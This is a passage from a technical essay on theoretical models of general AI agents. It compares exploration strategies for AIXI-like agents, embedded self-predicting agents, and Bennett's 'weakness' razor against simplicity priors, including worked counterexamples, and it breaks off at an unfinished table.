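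The proof depends on the agent continuing to try the policy that is best under each program that keeps some weight. As the weights settle, the true environment keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw it and follow the truly best policy. Any other program that keeps weight must therefore predict the results of that policy almost correctly. The policy that is best according to that program has a predicted value at least as high, and the agent follows it whenever it draws the program, so this prediction must also be almost correct. That policy is therefore nearly as good as the truly best one. The argument fails for AIXI because AIXI may never try the truly best policy.

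The guarantee still allows infinitely many mistakes. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments in which one action gives a reward of 0.5, while taking the other action twice gives nothing until some unknown step, after which it becomes the better choice. If that step never comes, the agent can rule out only the steps that have already passed, so it keeps checking forever, though less and less often. The agent therefore lacks the stronger property that the shortfall itself tends to zero with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter presented a different agent with that property in 2019.

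The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think that one is probably impossible for classes this large. In the button example, each extra bit in *One*'s length roughly halves its weight and roughly doubles the average wait. A 1,000-bit bias against *One* adds only about 693 to a passive predictor's error bound, but it could make this agent wait for around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws. Thompson sampling makes AIXI's permanent failure temporary, but the failure can still last longer than any agent will exist.

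### Seeking information or assuming the best

Laurent Orseau introduced the knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses actions by how much it expects the results to change its beliefs, instead of by expected reward. With *Same*, *Zero* and *One* weighted 32 to 1 to 1, a left press has an expected information gain of zero, while a right press has about 0.38 bits, because its result identifies the true program. The agent therefore presses right immediately. But it places no value on the reward it finds there, so it is not a complete design for an agent meant to maximize reward.

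Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines the two aims by adding information-seeking phases to an agent that otherwise maximises expected reward. Leike and Hutter cite his proof that BayesExp's average shortfall over time tends to zero, whatever the reference machine. This property, weak asymptotic optimality, neither implies nor follows from optimality in mean. The proof requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than time, a condition that Thompson sampling doesn't need.

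BayesExp investigates anything that would distinguish its hypotheses, and eventually learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't normally take. Thompson sampling tries only policies that are best in some program it considers possible. If the left button paid 0.6 and the right paid either 0.1 or 0.2, BayesExp would try the right button to find out which, while Thompson sampling would not, because the left is better either way.

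Optimistic agents, which Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied, act on whichever remaining hypothesis predicts the most reward. In the button example, *One* predicts a reward of 1 per press and the punishing environment predicts at most 0.6, so an optimistic agent presses right on its first move instead of after a long wait, however small the weight of *One*. But if every computable program is a candidate, some program that fits the history always predicts full reward, so optimism alone can't guide the agent's choice. The agent has to consider a limited set of programs at a time, and somebody has to decide which programs enter it first. A simplicity ordering could do this, but then the choice of language matters again.

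### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose instead that *Trap* is true, and one right press makes both buttons give a reward of 0 forever. The sampling agent eventually draws *One*, presses right and loses 0.6 on every later press. The dogmatic agent avoids the right button because it expects a bad outcome, so it continues to earn 0.6 per press. The sampling agent still counts as asymptotically optimal under the theorem, because after the mistake the best available policy also earns 0.

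This loss shows up as regret, the difference between the expected total reward of following the best policy from the start and that of the agent. In *Trap*, the sampling agent's regret grows by 0.6 per step. Leike and colleagues prove that if the environment is recoverable and the discounting is well behaved, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

Suppose one agent has followed the best policy from the start, and another followed the worst policy until step t and then switched to the best. An environment is recoverable if the difference between the values they can expect from step t on tends to zero as t grows. This condition is easier to satisfy if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, because it then has more time to repair the damage. If each reward always counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent's horizon never grows. Recovery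 then has to get faster and faster as t grows, which doesn't happen in many environments, even ones without permanent traps.

Exploration can also lose a lot of reward when no action has permanent effects. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines in which the first pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If there are 1,000 others and the first machine pays 0.99, an agent that maximises expected reward and discounts the future heavily enough stays with the first machine. Over 1,000 pulls, it earns 10 less than it would have on the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines on average before it finds the best one, and so loses about 500.

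BayesExp has a worse version of the same problem. According to Leike and Hutter, it must sometimes explore by taking actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Looking for a natural machine

If the dogmatic and indifferent machines are unnatural, another possible repair is to define "natural" and exclude them. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find such a definition without favouring any machine in advance. He proposed letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters making a simulation more likely. Machines that others can easily simulate would then be simulated often, and their long-run frequency would measure how natural they are.

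This works with two machines. If the process moves from machine A to B a quarter of the time, and from B to A half of the time, it spends two thirds of its time on A. But there are infinitely many universal machines, and Müller found that the process over all of them has no stationary distribution (a set of frequencies that stays the same from one step to the next), so the method gives no measure of naturalness.

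A more modest proposal is to accept an ordinary machine U as the standard and admit another machine only if the two have short interpreters for each other. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths of these interpreters for both of their bad machines. The test excludes the indifferent machine. Its description on U is short, since it has to specify little more than the agent's lifetime, but running U's programs on it takes an extra bit for every step of that lifetime.

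The dogmatic machine, which needs only four extra bits when ε is 0.1, is harder to exclude. Running its programs on U requires a description of U, the number ε and the policy the machine enforces. A complicated policy makes this description long, but "always press left" is very short. Requiring short interpreters therefore excludes complicated dogmas but not simple ones. A stricter limit would not help. Interpreters between ordinary programming languages are much longer than four bits, so any limit low enough to exclude the dogmatic machine would exclude most of them too.

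The test also doesn't justify using U as the standard. Someone who started with the dogmatic machine could apply the same test, and it would accept that machine and similar ones. Leike and Hutter conclude that the proposal only moves the choice to the reference machine.

### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI's hypotheses describe how the world responds to actions, but they don't describe the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen without believing that the game computes the player. A real agent is part of the world, where the same laws produce both its percepts and its actions.

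The most direct repair applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history, actions included, so hypotheses gain weight by predicting what the agent does as well as what it sees. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail at even very simple learning. In their example, the percept just repeats the action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the correct percepts tends to zero, while the probability under AIXI's usual mixture never falls below a fixed positive value.

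These sequences are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. The raw mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also show that with a small correction, rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1, the mixture learns every deterministic environment from any sequence of actions. It is not known whether this also holds for environments with chance.

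The underlying difficulty is that joint AIXI isn't computable, so none of its computable hypotheses describes its own behaviour exactly. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, set out to remove this difficulty. They replace environment programs with "universes", each of which generates both the actions and the percepts. From a weighted mixture of universes ρ, the agent obtains two predictions:

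- ρ(a | h), the probability that it will take action a after history h;
- ρ(e | h, a), the probability of percept e if it takes that action.

In the basic version, the agent plans with the second prediction and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It then updates the universes' weights using both its own action and the percept that follows.

To learn reliably, the mixture must give positive weight to the universe the agent inhabits, a condition called a "grain of truth". That universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on the mixture. Changing the mixture to include the agent may therefore change the agent, so that the new mixture no longer includes it. Meulemans and colleagues resolve this circularity with a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can query, and prove that such a predictor exists. An earlier solution uses a reflective oracle, an idealised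 device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. It randomises some answers to avoid paradoxes. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the oracle approach, partly because a program with unlimited time can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely.

If the agent's prior contains a grain of truth, its predictions of both its own future actions and its percepts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The result also covers worlds containing other agents of the same kind that predict one another. But all of them must use the same ideal predictor, which no real computer can run.

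Self-prediction also changes what counts as a good action. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent defects if it treats its choice as independent of its copy's choice. The embedded agent can instead treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and if it does, it cooperates.

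Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior over universes links the agent to its world in this way for every reference machine, though the choice of machine affects how strong each link is. If a policy and an environment each take 500 bits but share most of their code, a program for both together might take only 510. The pair then gets far more weight than it would if the agent treated the two as independent.

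### Does self-prediction remove the dependence on the prior?

The convergence theorem holds for any prior with a grain of truth, but like AIXI's guarantee, it covers only the history that occurs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some dogmatic beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. They add that self-prediction may make the problem worse, because the agent can treat deviating from the policy as evidence that it is in a bad world.

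For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to two universes. In the first, it presses the right button once in 1,000 times, and that button gives a reward of 1. In the second, it presses the right button 999 times in 1,000, and that button gives 0. The left button gives 0.6 in both. AIXI would put the expected reward of a right press at 0.5. The embedded agent treats a right press as evidence about itself. Because that press is 999 times more likely in the second universe, the expected reward drops to 0.001.

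Here the effect soon wears off. If the agent looks only one press ahead, it presses left twice and then tries the right button. By then it is so sure of being the kind of agent that presses left that one right press would no longer change that belief. The dogmatic beliefs in the theorem are constructed to prevent this.

This framework improves what the agent can represent, especially when it meets agents like itself, but the agent's behaviour still depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adding Thompson sampling or a similar method, and describe safe exploration as an open problem.

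### Is simplicity plus exploration enough?

A defender of the simplicity prior can reply that its remaining problems do not justify abandoning it. Nobody would choose the dogmatic machine's language to describe the world, and Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI. In some settings the prior needs no repair. If the agent knows that it is in a Markov decision process (a world whose next state depends only on the current state and action) where every state remains reachable, and it looks further and further ahead, maximising expected reward alone is asymptotically optimal.

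An agent that needs more exploration may need it only rarely. Leike and colleagues note that the class of hypotheses can include the universal mixture itself. If the mixture has a weight of 0.99, about 99 draws in 100 select it, and the agent then behaves like AIXI. The agent's score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure is close to the maximum, yet the sampling theorem still applies. Leike presents Thompson sampling as proof that Bayesian agents can have objective guarantees. On this view, the simplicity prior gives good predictions about whatever the agent tries, exploration makes it try enough, and a strange language only causes delay.

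This is a good case for keeping Bayesian learning, but a weaker one for preferring short programs. The sampling theorem holds for any prior that gives the true environment positive weight, including one that ranks a trillion long programs above every short one. Preferring short programs can only help by making the agent learn sooner, and how much sooner depends on how long the true program is in the chosen language.

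The defence is weakest where a mistake is permanent. No agent can learn whether the right button is a trap without pressing it, unless something else in the history gives a clue. If *One* and *Trap* both fit the agent's history, its decision must depend on the weights it started with, and more exploration cannot correct them in time.

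## What is weakness, and how does it differ from shortness?

AIXI weights environment programs by their length and then works out which action is best. Michael Timothy Bennett instead judges policies directly, without a model of the world. Of all the policies that agree with the examples so far, his rule picks the one that excludes the fewest possibilities. He calls this property weakness, much as logicians call a statement weak when it asserts little. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, sums up the rule as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary" and suggests the name Bennett's razor.

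### States, programs and statements

The definitions have changed slightly between papers. Bennett's *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (2026) has the clearest version. It renames weakness "freedom" because, he writes, people hated the old name.

Suppose that a lamp above the two buttons is either red or green, and the agent presses left or right. Ignore rewards for now. There are four possible states:

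1. The lamp is red and the agent presses left.
2. The lamp is red and the agent presses right.
3. The lamp is green and the agent presses left.
4. The lamp is green and the agent presses right.

Bennett writes Φ for the set of all states, here {1, 2, 3, 4}. A program is any set of states, p ⊆ Φ, and is true in the states it contains. For example, "the lamp is red" is the program {1, 2}, and "the agent presses left" is {1, 3}. Such a program is a fact that may or may not hold, unlike the programs in earlier sections, which a machine runs.

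A vocabulary v is a finite set of programs. Here it has four items: red, green, left and right. A statement is a set of items that can all be true together:

L_v = {l ⊆ v : some state belongs to every program in l}.

So {red, left} is a statement because both items are true in state 1, but {red, green} is not. This vocabulary has nine statements: four with one item, four with two, and the empty statement, which asserts nothing.

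The completions of a statement are the statements that contain it, including itself. Together they form its extension, and weakness is the size of the extension:

Ext(l) = {y ∈ L_v : l ⊆ y} and w(l) = |Ext(l)|.

The statement {left} has three completions: {left}, {red, left} and {green, left}. The statement {red, left} has only one completion, itself, because nothing more can be added without contradiction. The empty statement has all nine statements as completions.

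### Tasks and correct policies

A task is a pair ⟨I, O⟩, where I is a set of statements called inputs and O contains the correct outputs, which are completions of those inputs. In the example, suppose the agent has seen only that left is correct when the lamp is red. Then the only input is {red} and the only correct output is {red, left}.

A policy π is itself a statement. Given an input, the agent must choose an output that completes both the input and the policy. The policy is correct if the outputs it allows are exactly the correct ones:

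Ext(I) ∩ Ext(π) = O.

The input {red} has three completions: {red}, {red, left} and {red, right}. The policies {left} and {red, left} are correct because each allows only the second completion. The empty policy is incorrect because it allows all three. None of the other six statements is correct either.

Of the two correct policies, Bennett's rule selects {left} because it has three completions and {red, left} has one. This choice can matter when the task is enlarged. A child task α has a parent ω if I_α ⊂ I_ω and O_α ⊆ O_ω, so the parent keeps the old examples and adds new inputs. If the parent adds {green} and left is correct there too, {left} is correct for the parent, but {red, left} allows no output when the lamp is green. If the parent instead requires right under a green lamp, {left} is wrong. Bennett's optimality proofs are about which policy is more likely to succeed across all such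 parents.

The policy {red, left} is an odd rule of conduct because it requires the lamp to be red, and the agent doesn't control the lamp. The definitions don't separate the agent from its surroundings. Bennett (2023) defends this choice in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, arguing that software's performance depends on the hardware that interprets it and the world it acts in, so a theory should describe all three as one system.

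### Shorter statements are often weaker

Bennett measures the length of a statement by the number of items in it. Dropping an item makes a statement both shorter and weaker. If x is a proper part of y, every completion of y is also a completion of x, and x has at least one more, which is x itself. The two criteria therefore agree whenever one statement contains the other.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) uses a two-item vocabulary, {a, b}, to show how simple forms can coincide with weak constraints. The statement {a, b} has one completion, while {a} and {b} have two each. He says the vocabulary was chosen to make simplicity and weakness agree, but they would agree on these statements in any vocabulary, because {a, b} contains the other two.

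Weakness and shortness can favour different statements when neither statement contains the other. Bennett gives the example "all things are blue crabs", which is short but rules out almost everything, and notes that a complex utterance may assert nothing. Bennett's vocabulary for generative models (systems that produce text or images) provides a numerical case. Each item in it forbids one output in one context, so a policy's length is the number of these prohibitions it contains. Every context must keep at least one output, so if a policy permits *a* outputs in a context, its completions can keep any of 2ᵃ − 1 nonempty selections of them. The policy's weakness is the product of these numbers over all contexts.

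Suppose there are three contexts, each with seven possible outputs. One policy permits all seven outputs in the first context and only one in each of the others. It forbids 12 outputs in total and has 127 × 1 × 1 = 127 completions. A second policy permits three, three and two outputs. It forbids 13 but has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 completions, so the policy with the longer list of forbidden outputs is the weaker one. The number of completions depends only on which outputs a policy permits. Bennett points out that a model may permit many outputs and still produce one of them almost every time.

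This example shows that two statements can differ in this way. A learner choosing between them would also need both to be correct for the same task, which the example does not show.

### The 2023 counterexample

Bennett presents a task in which the shortest correct policy and the weakest are supposed to differ. The vocabulary has eleven items, a to h, j, k and z, and Bennett lists six statements as the whole language. The inputs are {a, b} and {e, b}. The correct outputs are the first and fourth statements in this table.

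| Statement | Input it completes | Correct output? | Contains z? | Contains j and k? | Contains j? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d, j, k, z} | {a, b} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {e, b, c, d, k} | {e, b} | no | no | no | no |
| {a, f, c, d, j} | none | no | no | no | yes |
| {e, b, g, d, j, k, z} | {e, b} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {a, f, c, h, j, k} | none | no | no | yes | yes |
| {e, f, g, h, j, k} | none | no | no | yes | yes |

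The paper gives two correct policies, {z} and {j, k}. Each allows the two correct outputs and excludes the second statement, the only wrong output. The shortest-policy rule chooses {z} because it has one item, while {j, k} has two. Bennett's rule chooses {j, k} because it has four completions, while {z} has two.

However, the paper omits a third correct policy, {j}, which the table shows also allows both correct outputs and excludes the wrong one. {j} has five completions, so it is weaker than {j, k}, and it is as short as {z}. The weakest correct policy is therefore also one of the shortest. The example still shows that choosing by length alone may miss the weakest policy, since {z} and {j} tie on length, but it does not show that choosing the weakest policy requires choosing a longer one.

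Changing one letter of the third statement, to make it {a, b, c, d, j}, fixes this. The statement then completes the input {a, b} and becomes a second wrong output. {j} allows it, so {j} is no longer correct. {z} is now the only shortest correct policy, with two completions, and {j, k} is the weakest, with four.

A further problem concerns what counts as a statement. Under the paper's own definition, every set of items that can be true together is a statement. If the six listed statements are full descriptions of states, each part of them must count too, including the inputs and the policies, which are missing from the list of six. On that count the order is reversed:

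- {z} belongs to 64 parts of the first statement and 64 parts of the fourth. Sixteen parts are common to both, so {z} has 64 + 64 − 16 = 112 completions.
- {j, k} belongs to 32, 32, 16 and 16 parts of the four statements that contain it. After removing the repeats, it has 77 completions.

The shorter policy is now also the weaker one, and the two policies no longer allow the same outputs. For example, {a, b, z} completes an input and contains z but not j or k, so only {z} allows it. It isn't one of the two correct outputs, so {z} is not a correct policy for the stated task. {j, k} is also incorrect because it allows {a, b, j, k}, which isn't a correct output either. No policy is correct for this task.

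### When the full definition leaves no conflict

The same problem arises whenever every part of a description counts as a statement and every input has at least one correct output, because the shortest correct policy is then always the weakest.

To see why, take two correct policies, π and ρ, and any input i. Some correct output contains both i and π, so their items can be true together, and their combination is a statement. This statement completes i and π, so π allows it and it must be correct. But ρ allows every correct output, so the combination must contain ρ. Hence any item that is in ρ but not in π belongs to i. The same holds for every input, so the two policies can differ only in items that all the inputs share. Dropping these shared items doesn't change which outputs a policy allows. The remaining items are the same for every correct policy, and they form the policy that is both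 shortest and weakest.

In the lamp example, the child task's inputs share only the item red, and the two correct policies, {left} and {red, left}, differ only in that item. Under the full definition, a real conflict can arise only in a task where some input has no correct output.

The full definition also excludes the policy that best fits the idea of weakness. For example, we could add an item called "rule" to the vocabulary, meaning "if the lamp is red, press left". It is true in states 1, 3 and 4. For the child task, {rule} is not correct, because it allows the output {red, rule}. That output can be true only in state 1, where the agent does press left, but it doesn't list the item left. The definition compares only the items in a statement, not what they imply.

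Counting only full descriptions of states gives a more sensible result and fits the razor better. Each of the four states then has one description, which lists everything true in it. {rule} allows three of these descriptions, {left} allows two and {red, left} allows one. All three policies are correct for the child task, and the weakest is {rule}, which leaves the choice open when the lamp is green. The repaired counterexample shows that the shortest policy still need not be the weakest under this count, but that claim depends on which statements one counts.

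### Version spaces and Popper

A similar idea appeared in machine learning long before Bennett. In 1982 Tom Mitchell described an algorithm that tracks the version space, the set of all hypotheses consistent with the examples so far. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* calls one hypothesis more general than another if the other implies it. "Music" is more general than "music and not academic", and "true", which excludes nothing, is the most general hypothesis.

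Mitchell's method stores the most general and the most specific of the remaining hypotheses as two boundaries, rather than choosing a single hypothesis. According to *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024), anything inside the specific boundary is certain to be a positive example, and anything outside the general boundary is certain to be negative. New positive examples expand the specific boundary, and new negative examples shrink the general one. The learner can't classify anything between the two with certainty, and it can tell which cases these are.

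A weakest correct policy is always one of the most general correct policies, because a more general policy would have more completions. But there may be several most general correct policies, none of which implies another, and Mitchell's ordering doesn't rank them. Weakness compares them by the number of completions each has. Bennett distinguishes this count, which applies to a single policy, from the size of a version space.

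With only positive examples, nothing would ever rule out "true", the most general hypothesis, and the weakest policy would be the empty one. Bennett's tasks avoid this because, for an observed input, any output that isn't listed as correct is wrong. A learner that has only seen some good actions doesn't know whether other actions are wrong.

Karl Popper gave scientists the opposite advice, which was to prefer hypotheses that rule out a great deal because there are more ways for them to fail. *GEAR* (2025), a method for evaluating hypotheses, draws on Popper in favouring those that make predictions for more unseen cases. They can be tested more often, and surviving the tests makes them more credible. "The left button always gives 0.6" can be tested in more cases than "the left button gives 0.6 when the lamp is red". Popper would try the first claim until it failed, although the second leaves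 more outcomes open. Confusingly, people call both a broad law and a permissive hypothesis "general", although the broad law forbids more.

Probability theory gives narrow predictions a similar advantage. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it may give little to the one that occurs. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that the right button gives 1, and another gives equal probability to 0, 0.6 and 1. If the agent presses right and receives 1, Bayes' rule triples the weight of the first hypothesis relative to the second. The second hypothesis was weaker before the press, and that weakness lowered its relative weight once the agent saw the result.

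Bennett and Popper need not contradict each other. An explanation that permits everything is useless for predicting what will happen, but a rule of conduct that permits many actions may be excellent if those actions are good.

### Ranking worlds and ranking behaviour

The dispute with AIXI involves the same difference. Solomonoff's prior ranks environment programs, which predict percepts, whereas Bennett's rule ranks policies, which constrain outputs. Bennett acknowledges this when he writes that AIXI uses simplicity to estimate "model veracity", while he wants a policy that classifies correct outputs.

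The two rankings have little in common, as the earlier environment programs show. *Zero*, *Same* and *One* each predict exactly one reward for each button. If the contexts are the two presses and the possible outputs are the rewards 0, 0.6 and 1, each program permits one output in each context and has a weakness of 1 × 1 = 1. The programs therefore tie on weakness, as would any deterministic environment programs described in this way. The hypothesis "left gives 0.6 and right gives anything" has a weakness of 1 × 7 = 7 and would rank first. But it makes no prediction about the right button, so an agent can't use it to decide whether that button is worth pressing.

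AIXI also does not look for a short policy. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI's policy is not computable for any universal Turing machine, so no program of any length produces it. An agent can prefer short hypotheses about the world and still behave in a way that has no short description. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that maximising simplicity and maximising weakness are not mutually exclusive. For example, an agent could use a simplicity prior to predict the results of each action and then prefer the weakest policy among those with good predicted results.

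*The Wrong Razor* (2026) nevertheless argues directly against the Solomonoff agent, claiming that the ideal interactive agent maximises weakness instead. An earlier version of its abstract objects that, under description length, the ranking of interactive policies depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter's results support that objection. But AIXI ranks policies by expected reward, and the dependence enters through its beliefs about the world. Replacing short policies with weak ones would not correct those beliefs.

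One fair way to compare weakness and shortness is to use each to choose among policies for the same tasks in the same vocabulary, as Bennett's 2023 paper does. This tests whether short policies generalise as well as weak ones, but it provides little evidence about Solomonoff's prior, which depends on the lengths in bits of programs that describe environments.

The other form would put two complete agents in the same environments and compare the rewards they collect. AIXI is already a complete agent, at least in theory, but Bennett's rule would need several additions, beginning with a way to use rewards to decide which outputs are correct. Bennett calls an output correct if it completes the task to an acceptable degree with acceptable probability, and leaves reward outside the scope of his paper. Suppose an agent has pressed left ten times and received a reward of 0.6 each time. Someone must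 decide whether 0.6 is acceptable. If it is, pressing left is correct, and pressing right counts as wrong because it isn't on the list of correct outputs, even though the agent has never tried it. If 0.6 isn't acceptable, the history contains no correct output to learn from.

The weakness agent would also need a way to choose among the outputs its policy permits, since the definitions say only that it must select one. And it would have to collect its own examples. Bennett's child task includes the inputs and correct outputs, whereas AIXI's worst failures occur because the agent never takes the action that would supply the missing example.

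## Is the weakest correct policy provably the most likely to generalise?

A learner that has seen only the child task must choose among several correct policies, and it succeeds if its choice is also correct for the parent. In 2023, Bennett claimed to have proved that choosing the weakest of these policies is both sufficient and necessary to maximise the chance of success. The proof assumes that every task in the vocabulary is equally likely.

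### The 2023 proofs

The first proposition, on sufficiency, divides the statements of the language into two groups. The seen group contains every completion of the child's inputs, and the unseen group contains everything else. Let n be the number of unseen statements, and let u be the number of them that a given policy allows. The argument has four steps:

1. All correct policies allow the same seen statements, namely the child's correct outputs. They can differ in weakness only through u, so a weaker policy has a larger u.
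2. The unseen group has 2ⁿ subsets. Bennett treats each as a task to which the learner might have to generalise.
3. Of these subsets, 2ᵘ contain only statements that the policy allows. Bennett treats these as the tasks to which the policy does generalise.
4. The probability of generalising is therefore 2ᵘ/2ⁿ, which is highest for the weakest policy.

In the lamp example, where the correct policies are {left} and {red, left}, three of the nine statements complete the child's only input, {red}, which leaves six unseen. {left} allows two of those six, {left} and {green, left}, while {red, left} allows none. The formula therefore gives {left} a probability of 4/64 and {red, left} a probability of 1/64.

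The second proposition concerns necessity. A policy can be correct for the parent only if it allows all the parent's correct outputs, so it needs at least as many completions as the parent has correct outputs. The weakest policy is the most likely to have enough, and Bennett therefore concludes that the learner must choose it.

But a policy can have enough completions without having the right ones. Suppose the parent adds a green lamp, and the correct response is to press right. The parent then has two correct outputs. The policy {left} has three completions, but {green, right} is not one of them. Every successful policy must be weak enough, but this alone doesn't show that the weakest policy succeeds most often.

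### What the formula counts

The first proof goes wrong at step 3. Under Bennett's definition, a correct policy must allow all the correct outputs and no others. For any set of inputs, a policy allows one set of outputs, so it is correct for exactly one task with those inputs. A weaker policy may be correct for a different task, but not for more tasks.

In the lamp example, suppose the parent adds the input {green} and leaves the verdicts for the red lamp unchanged. The new input has three completions: {green}, {green, left} and {green, right}. Any of their eight subsets could be the set of correct completions. The policy {left} is correct if {green, left} is the only correct completion, and the policy {red, left} is correct if none of the three completions is correct. Each policy is therefore correct in one of the eight cases.

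The same holds for every other way of enlarging the task. Any of the other eight statements in the language can serve as a new input, which gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 larger sets of inputs. Each policy is correct for one parent per set, or 255 parents in all, so the two policies tie if all parents are equally likely. This argument is not Bennett's, but it follows from his definitions and applies beyond the lamp example. For any child task, the weakest correct policy, the shortest one and one chosen at random are all equally likely to be correct for the parent. Bennett allows that another criterion may win on hand-picked pairs of tasks but says it must do worse on average, whereas by this count it does equally well on average.

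Bennett's formula does correctly give a different probability, that a policy is compatible with the parent, meaning that it allows every output the parent requires, although it may also allow wrong ones. Suppose the parent requires a random set of unseen outputs. Of the 64 possible sets, {left} allows every member of four: the empty set, the two sets with one of its unseen completions, and the set with both. The policy {red, left} does so only for the empty set. Their probabilities of being compatible are therefore 4/64 and 1/64, which match the formula.

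Bennett's treatment of a learner with no examples shows the difference. The formula ranks the empty statement highest, because all nine statements are completions of it, and gives it a probability of generalising of 2⁹/2⁹ = 1. Yet the empty statement is not a correct policy even for the original child task, because it allows the agent to press right under a red lamp. Bennett explains the choice by saying that a learner with no information should assume nothing. Assuming nothing avoids contradicting the world, but it doesn't make the learner's answers correct.

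A defender of the theorem could object that the tie relies on strange tasks. The policy {red, left} succeeds under a green lamp only if no output is correct there. If we exclude every parent in which some input has no correct output, {left} is correct for 31 of the remaining parents and {red, left} for only 7, so weakness has an advantage even by the standard of exact correctness. But when every input has a correct output and every part of a description counts as a statement, the shortest correct policy is also the weakest, so shortness has the same advantage.

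### The restated theorem

In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) credits the AI researcher Nora Belrose with noticing that he had miscounted the tasks. He calls the error significant and gives a corrected proof. In August 2026, he wrote that later work had "repaired and restated" the result.

The new proof gives each policy a "policy task", whose correct outputs are all of the policy's completions. Bennett argues that any parent the learner could learn is either the policy task of one of the child's correct policies or a child of such a task. The learner should therefore choose the policy whose policy task has the most children. He treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, even if their inputs differ, because he regards them as the same goal in different circumstances. He then counts 2ᵘ non-equivalent parents and gets the same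 formula as before. The theorem still assumes that tasks are uniformly distributed.

The new proof has the same problem because it again counts tasks with which the policy is merely compatible. A task can be a child of a policy task if all its correct outputs are among the policy's completions, even if the policy also allows wrong ones. For example, a parent task might have the inputs {red} and {green} and only one correct output, {red, left}. This task is a child of the policy task of {left}, but {left} is not a correct policy for it because {left} also allows {green, left}.

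This is easy to miss because Bennett counts tasks such as the following two as one. In the first, {red} is the only input and {red, left} is the only correct output, so the policy {left} is correct. The second adds {green} as an input but keeps the same correct output, so {left} is incorrect.

Suppose we accept the equivalence anyway, and count the sets of outputs for which a policy is exactly correct given some larger set of inputs. In the lamp example, there are three such sets for {left} and one for {red, left}. The formula gives four for {left}, but one of those cannot occur, because it contains {left} and {red, left} without {green, left}, and any input that has {left} as a completion also has {green, left} as one.

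The weaker policy still does better in this example, but not in every case. Suppose one policy leaves open three further items that can all be true together, which gives it eight completions. Another leaves open five items, of which at most one can be true, so it has six completions. Suppose also that the child task has a single input, which contradicts both policies, and no correct outputs. Both policies are then correct for the child. Counting the empty set, the first policy is exactly correct for 20 sets of outputs and the second for 33. The first policy is weaker but has the lower count because a set that contains an output must also contain all of that output's completions, and the first policy's completions are more closely nested, so fewer sets meet this condition. The restated theorem therefore does not establish that the weakest policy is the most likely to be exactly correct.

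### Exchangeable demands

Bennett's 2026 work gives the claim a better foundation by specifying more about what the future may require. According to *The Wrong Razor*, the weakest correct policy is Bayes optimal if the unseen requirements are exchangeable, meaning that no other choice has a higher chance of success under the assumed probabilities. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* states more generally that, under exchangeable demands, a policy with more unseen completions is never less likely to generalise than one with fewer, and is more likely to do so except in degenerate cases.

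In a finite language, demands are exchangeable if swapping any two unseen outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probability of a set of demands then depends only on its size. If the parent requires one of the six unseen statements in the lamp example, {left} allows it with probability 2/6 and {red, left} with probability 0. If the parent requires two, there are 15 possible pairs, and {left} allows only one of them in full. In general, a policy with u unseen completions allows all the required outputs in C(u, k) of the C(n, k) possible sets of size k, and this fraction never falls as u rises.

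If success means compatibility, this argument for weakness is sound. It also covers more than the uniform case, because the number of demands can follow any distribution. One degenerate case is a parent that requires nothing new, where every policy succeeds.

Exchangeability is still a strong assumption, because it means that nothing in the child task can make one unseen output more likely than another. For example, an agent that has learned to press left under a red lamp would have no more reason to expect left than right under a green lamp.

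Bennett also proves an exact version for the vocabulary in which each item forbids one output in one context. Each new context independently requires a nonempty set of outputs, and all such sets are equally likely. If there are m possible outputs and the policy permits a of them, the probability that it permits everything required is

(2ᵃ − 1)/(2ᵐ − 1).

With several new contexts, these probabilities multiply, and so do the numbers of completions. The observed contexts contribute the same factor to the weakness of every correct policy, so the probability of compatibility is exactly proportional to weakness.

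The result depends on each context having its own demand. In the earlier example of two policies over three contexts with seven outputs each, the first policy permits 7, 1 and 1 outputs and the second permits 3, 3 and 2. If all three contexts are new and each has its own demand, the second policy is more likely to be compatible, by 147 to 127, the ratio of their weaknesses. If there is instead just one demand, equally likely to be any of the 21 combinations of context and output, the first policy is more likely to be compatible, because it permits nine combinations and the second permits eight. Bennett acknowledges that pooling demands across contexts can reverse the ranking. Treating all possibilities as equally likely therefore favours weakness only under some definitions of a possibility.

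### Three ways to score a policy

Bennett states that his theorem does not penalise extra outputs in unseen contexts. Comparing policies that allow one, three or all four of the possible outputs in a single unseen context shows how much this matters.

| What counts as success | One output allowed | Three outputs allowed | Four outputs allowed |
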